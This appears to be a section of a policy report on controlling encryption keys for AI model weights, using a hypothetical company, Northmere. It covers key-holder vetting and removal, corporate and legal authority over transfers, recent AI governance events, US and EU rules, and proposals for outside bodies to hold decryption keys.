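### Screening that continues after the appointment

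The draft SL5 standard calls for rescreening every 13 months, so a custodian who waited as long as Jia Tan did before acting would face at least two more checks after being appointed. Thiergart and colleagues also call for a new check if monitoring reveals a concern or a person moves to a more sensitive role.

Everyone fills in a detailed disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. Staff renew their access agreements at least once a year, and the duties become stricter with each level. For example, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs at the third level, give notice of travel at the fourth, and accept restrictions after employment at the fifth.

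Repeated screening could reveal new debts or a new loyalty, but a state agency that can build a convincing false identity can probably maintain it through two more checks. Northmere's trustee and non-executive directors are not ordinary employees, so the company would have to put the same duties in their contracts.

The draft allows provisional access during vetting, with extra safeguards. Northmere shouldn't give a provisional key-holder a backup share, because the company would have to reshare again if that person failed the checks.

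### A key-holder who stops answering

A key-holder who stops responding might be dead, in hospital, on a long flight or in captivity. If the other key-holders can't remove them, the seat may stay unusable for years. But if removal is too easy, an attacker can get rid of a key-holder by cutting off their communications.

Hacking Distributed describes three business partners who wanted to require all three signatures to spend their shared bitcoin, but worried that if one of them died, the money would be locked up forever. Letting two partners act whenever they said the third was missing wouldn't solve this, because any two could lie and take the money.

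Zhang, Daian and colleagues, in *Paralysis Proofs*, a 2019 paper, proposed a system that first gives the missing partner a chance to respond:

1. Two partners accuse the third of being unreachable.
2. A program in a trusted execution environment prepares two payments. The first sets aside a tiny amount of bitcoin that the accused partner can spend immediately. The second gives control of the shared money to the two accusers, but it must also spend the tiny amount, which it can do only after about 24 hours.
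3. If the accused partner spends the tiny amount first, the second payment becomes invalid and they keep their control.
4. Otherwise the accusers can complete the second payment after 24 hours, and the accused partner loses their control.

The researchers tried both outcomes on Bitcoin's test network. A user who answered a false accusation kept control, while one who had disappeared lost it after 24 hours.

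Zhang and colleagues put the accusation and the reply on a public blockchain, where it is hard to block a message. If the program instead messaged the accused partner directly and started a timer, an attacker who controlled the network could delay the reply until time ran out. They assume that the accused can always reach the blockchain. A kidnapper who has taken the accused's devices can prevent this, and so can the police, as the Multichain case shows.

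Removing someone could also give the other partners too much power. Suppose any three of four people can act together, and one disappears. If the threshold then drops to two, any two of the remaining three can ignore the third, whose agreement had been necessary. Northmere should therefore still require four approvals after it removes a silent key-holder.

A 24-hour deadline is also too short for someone who is seriously ill. Northmere could ask each key-holder to sign a message every month. If a key-holder missed one, the company would try phone calls, letters, a visit and a contact person chosen in advance. In the meantime, two objections would cancel any transfer. After 30 days of silence, the other key-holders could propose a removal, which would still go through the 14-day queue. A single reply from the missing person would cancel the removal.

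Before the key-holder's removal took effect, someone independent would need to find out what had happened to them. If the key-holder had died, the replacement could go ahead. If they might be in captivity or detention, Northmere should freeze all transfers, because an attacker might want the key-holder removed. Northmere's models could keep running during the freeze.

This process removes only key-holders who are silent. One who answers every monthly message but refuses to consider any proposal would stay unless the others removed them through an ordinary proposal with four approvals.

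## When boards, courts and governments hold the authority

Northmere's key-holders decide who joins and leaves their group. Legally, though, a company's board normally has the power to appoint people and give orders, and courts and governments can overrule the board. A board, court or government still can't move a key unless someone who controls it obeys.

### Legal authority and technical control

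Suppose Northmere's board votes to move the weight key to a new head of security. The vote is lawful, but the service that guards the key counts only key-holders' signatures, so the transfer fails if three key-holders object. The board might also forbid the export of a readable copy to a partner, but the export still goes through if four key-holders approve it and fewer than three others object. The board can dismiss or sue the four afterwards, but it can't get the copy back.

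Likewise, a court can order a key-holder to sign, and can fine or jail one who refuses, but it can't produce the signature itself.

Northmere can narrow this gap by making its charter, contracts and key policy consistent. Under the law of Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, the board manages the company unless the law or the charter provides otherwise. The 14-day procedure therefore belongs in the charter. The board could quickly rewrite an internal policy by itself, but amending the charter normally requires a shareholder vote as well.

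In their contracts, key-holders would promise to follow the procedure, use their own judgement and hand back their cards when they leave. The company would promise not to punish an honest objection. The key policy in the software must use the same numbers as the charter. If the charter requires a 14-day wait but someone has set the software to seven days, the key will move after seven.

The documents also need a rule for conflicts. As in Northmere's other emergencies, an order from the board to stop a model or disable a key can take effect at once. An order to hand over a key should enter the queue as a proposal. If three key-holders obstruct it in bad faith, the board can ask a court to make them withdraw their objections. Going to court is slow, but a thief with stolen credentials is unlikely to use it to force a transfer.

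If a court orders a transfer in less than 14 days, Northmere can tell all seven key-holders and ask the judge to let the waiting period run while the court hears objections. The judge may refuse, and might not accept a delay the company created as an excuse for not complying.

### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's crisis shows how an immediate transfer can fail even when the people ordering it have the legal right to. A non-profit board of six controlled the company, and four of its members removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without a waiting period.

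| Date in November 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 | The board announces that Altman has not been consistently candid with it, and makes Mira Murati interim chief executive. Greg Brockman loses his post as chair and resigns as president |
| 19 | Talks about Altman's return fail, and the board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear |
| 20 | Microsoft offers jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. More than 700 of about 770 employees threaten to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who removed Altman |
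| 21 (late evening) | OpenAI announces a deal for Altman to return under a mostly new board |

The directors could dismiss Altman but could not make the staff stay. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat and learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. But it supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to its technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that week that Microsoft could continue OpenAI's work if OpenAI disappeared.

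The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for OpenAI. According to the company's summary, the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion but had rushed, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. A 14-day wait would have revealed the staff's reaction before the decision took effect. It would also have given Altman two more weeks in office to organise against the directors.

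No public evidence suggests that anyone moved weights or keys during those five days. Northmere could use its emergency power to suspend a chief executive's approvals while the permanent change was pending.

### OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the company that runs the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures or halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can observe the company's board meetings but isn't on that board.

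Anthropic gave a similar role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the plan Anthropic published in 2023, the trust would first elect one of five directors, then more as time passed and the company raised money, reaching a majority within four years.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, set out the rules that would apply to it as a listed company. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the trust will elect most of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

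The founders will also hold power through Founder LLC, a company whose single share will carry 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven co-founders will direct the company. Four people can therefore decide such a vote, without the 14-day wait that follows when four people approve a transfer at Northmere. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* adds that each continuing founder has one vote. If two founders left and a majority of the rest were enough, three people could decide.

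The table compares the parts of the two arrangements that matter for a staged transfer.

| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | OpenAI must tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant governance changes | Under the 2023 plan, Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain major actions |
| Delay | No fixed period, but the committee can hold back a release until the company meets its demands | No fixed period for a release |
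| Veto | The committee can halt a release | Only indirectly, through the directors |
| Override | The foundation's board can change who sits on the committee, and the attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's undertakings | A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without its consent |

Under the 2023 plan, the shareholder majority needed for that last step would rise as the trust gained seats. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that oversees them. He also considers the trust better suited to general corporate governance than to AI safety.

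A future rule at Anthropic comes closer to a staged transfer. Once most founders have left and their special stock is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, serving three-year terms. If one group faces election each year, replacing a majority this way will take at least two elections. The filing also covers the loss of the trust's own stock. The directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit rules, whoever acquired that stock. This duty would give a court grounds to act against them but would not physically stop them from ordering staff to hand over a key.

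### The Fable 5 suspension

Governments can act faster than any of these bodies. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected partners, on 9 June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic received an export-control order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The order took effect immediately and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

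The company objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that several less capable models it tested could find the same vulnerabilities. The company is defending its own product in this account, although it also says that US government testers called its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

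The government lifted the order in stages, letting a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifting the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a filter that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the model was unavailable for 18 days, but reports that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) also reports the lifting.

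This was an immediate order, with no proposal, waiting period or chance to cancel. It restricted access and gave nobody the weights, so it resembles the emergency suspensions that Northmere allows without a wait. But those suspensions expire unless key-holders extend them, and whoever imposes one must explain it to all seven key-holders within a day.

A similar order covering weight keys could also disrupt a group of key-holders. Suppose three of Northmere's seven key-holders are foreign nationals, since it has good reasons to choose people from several countries. If the order stopped those three from approving or objecting, all four remaining key-holders would have to agree to any transfer, so one refusal would block it. An attacker could also force a transfer by controlling four people instead of five. An objection doesn't give anyone access to a model, so Northmere should let key-holders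 object through a system that has no access to the weights. It should also ask its lawyers beforehand whether foreign key-holders could keep using that system under such an order.

### The 30-day review before release

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which offers developers a slower and voluntary route. Under the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Because this period precedes the first release to partners, it may end well before the public gets the model. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities.

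Officials presented the detailed framework to companies on 4 August. Unnamed sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that developers would limit their own employees' access during the review, store the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. These measures would also make it harder for an insider to steal the model before release. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases.

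The review includes notice and delay, two parts of a staged transfer, but no formal power to cancel. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance, so a developer can legally go ahead after 30 days even if officials object.

In practice, officials may still be able to stop a release. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls the scheme "voluntary in name only" because a company that doesn't cooperate could face export controls. In June, before the framework existed, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request. After the Fable 5 order, developers may treat such requests as binding.

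Companies later agreed to outside checks, but their published commitments don't cover the transfer of keys. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord that includes internal controls and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). US officials and the signers discussed deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could check who holds each key only if the company included that in the audit's scope.

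### What SB 53 and the EU code require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The developer must also report a theft of weights that causes death or injury, normally within 15 days of discovering it.

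Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to record where they store unreleased weights, encrypt them, protect the keys in secure hardware, control access and guard against insiders. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they meet the AI Act's duty to protect their most capable models.

Neither text requires a specific number of approvers or a waiting period. Whether a transfer is "unauthorised" depends largely on the company's own rules. If those rules let the chief executive hand over the weight key without anyone else's approval, doing so may not violate either text.

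Northmere can make skipping its 14-day procedure a breach of state law, as well as of company policy, by describing the procedure in the framework it publishes under SB 53. It should also promise to put any change to the procedure through the queue. SB 53 only requires a developer to publish a materially changed framework, with the reasons for the change, within 30 days of making it. Without the promise, Northmere could weaken the procedure first and tell the public afterwards.

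### Merger control as a legal waiting period

Merger law has used mandatory waiting periods for decades. In the United States, the buyer and seller in a large deal must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days before completing it.

| Part of a staged transfer | US merger review |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Both companies file details of one particular deal |
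| Waiting period | Usually 30 days. If officials demand more information, the wait normally lasts until 30 days after both companies have supplied it |
| Cancellation | Officials must persuade a court to block the deal |
| Execution | If nobody blocks it, the companies may complete the deal |
| Expiry | They must file again if they haven't completed it within a year |

During the wait, the buyer must not take control of the target. In January 2025, three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million because the buyers had begun to direct the target's operations before the wait ended. A company buying Northmere should not receive readable weights during the review, even to inspect what it is paying for, because it could keep a copy if the deal were blocked.

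The law also lets officials extend the waiting period when a deal raises hard questions. Northmere could copy this by pausing the waiting period until a proposer has answered the key-holders' questions. A limit on the number of pauses would keep key-holders from blocking transfers with repeated requests for information.

In a merger review, officials assess whether a deal would harm competition, not whether the buyer can guard the weights. A separate committee, CFIUS, examines foreign purchases for national security risks. It has up to 45 days for a first review and normally another 45 for an investigation. The president can block such a purchase or order the buyer to undo it. Neither process covers the ordinary replacement of a chief executive or key-holder, so a company needs its own waiting period for those changes.

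### Giving keys to an outside body

All these legal rules leave the developer's staff in control of the machines. Some proposals would instead give a key to a body the developer can't dismiss or direct.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes "model locking" and "offline licensing" in a plan for halting dangerous AI development worldwide. In one form of model locking, the developer keeps the weights encrypted, and a regulator or treaty body holds a key needed to decrypt them. The regulator or treaty body uses attestation to identify approved machines and releases the key only to them. With offline licensing, chips stop working unless they receive a fresh licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that not all the mechanisms are ready, especially those that require hardware changes.

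The outside body's power depends on what it holds.

| The outside body has | Can it read the weights without the developer's approval? | Can it stop the developer from using them? |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | Yes, if it obtains an encrypted copy | Yes |
| One of two keys, both needed | No | Yes, at the next decryption |
| Only the power to cancel transfers | No | No, but it can block a new holder |

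For the second arrangement, Northmere would encrypt the data key twice, once under its own weight key and once under the regulator's key. A thief would need both keys. But the weights would become unreadable if either side permanently lost its key, so each would need a backup.

Locking the weights doesn't work if the developer has kept an unlocked copy. It could make one during training, when the weights have to be readable in its machines' memory. The outside body would therefore have to supervise training or have some other reliable way to check that no readable copy remained.

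Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed a related system in his 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*. Large AI machines would contain a chip that let them keep running only if three international bodies signed a permission every week. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies couldn't keep one country's machines running while stopping another's. Buterin suggested it as a way to slow AI development worldwide for a year or two in a crisis.

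In Buterin's system, silence stops the machines, whereas at Northmere a transfer goes ahead if nobody objects. The first rule is safer if all three bodies are watching poorly, but makes failure more disruptive. Suppose each body independently has a 1% chance of failing to sign in a given week. The chance of at least one shutdown in a year is:

```
if all three must sign:   1 − 0.99^(3 × 52)         = 79%
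if any two are enough:    1 − (1 − 0.000298)^52    = 1.5%
```

The weekly chance that at least two bodies fail to sign is 0.000298. Requiring only two of the three signatures would prevent most accidental shutdowns, but two allied governments could then outvote the third. The figures don't include deliberate refusal, which is more likely when the bodies represent rival countries. A grace period of a few weeks would help with a technical fault but not with a lasting political dispute.

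A government with a key could also use it to extract favours. The defence think tank RUSI warns in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that, without shared standards, each developer must negotiate access alone and governments can more easily influence what that developer sells. A regulator that could block any decryption would have even more influence. Requiring several independent bodies to agree makes this kind of abuse harder but causes more deadlocks.

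Secrecy would make such pressure hard to detect. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the US review framework was still unpublished. RUSI contrasts the American approach with that of the EU, where published law sets out the AI Office's powers to request information and evaluate models. An outside key-holder could likewise publish its rules and voting record, and show any confidential reasons to a court.

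Some developers stay outside the scheme. The US review excludes open models, according to Axios, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports worries that companies left out of the briefing won't volunteer. MacCarthy wants reviews to include open models. He argues that a US ban on a dangerous open model could still reach the websites and cloud companies that host it, though he concedes that US law can't easily reach offshore operators. RUSI expects restrictions on closed US models to push other countries to use open models and build their own.

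Al Ramiah and colleagues propose controlling and tracking the chips that all developers need. This would cover rivals who refuse to lock their models, but it depends on international agreements that don't yet exist.

Northmere could give a regulator a smaller role without waiting for a treaty, by letting it only cancel proposals to export readable weights. A captured regulator could then obstruct exports but not steal a model, and an unresponsive one would not shut a model down.
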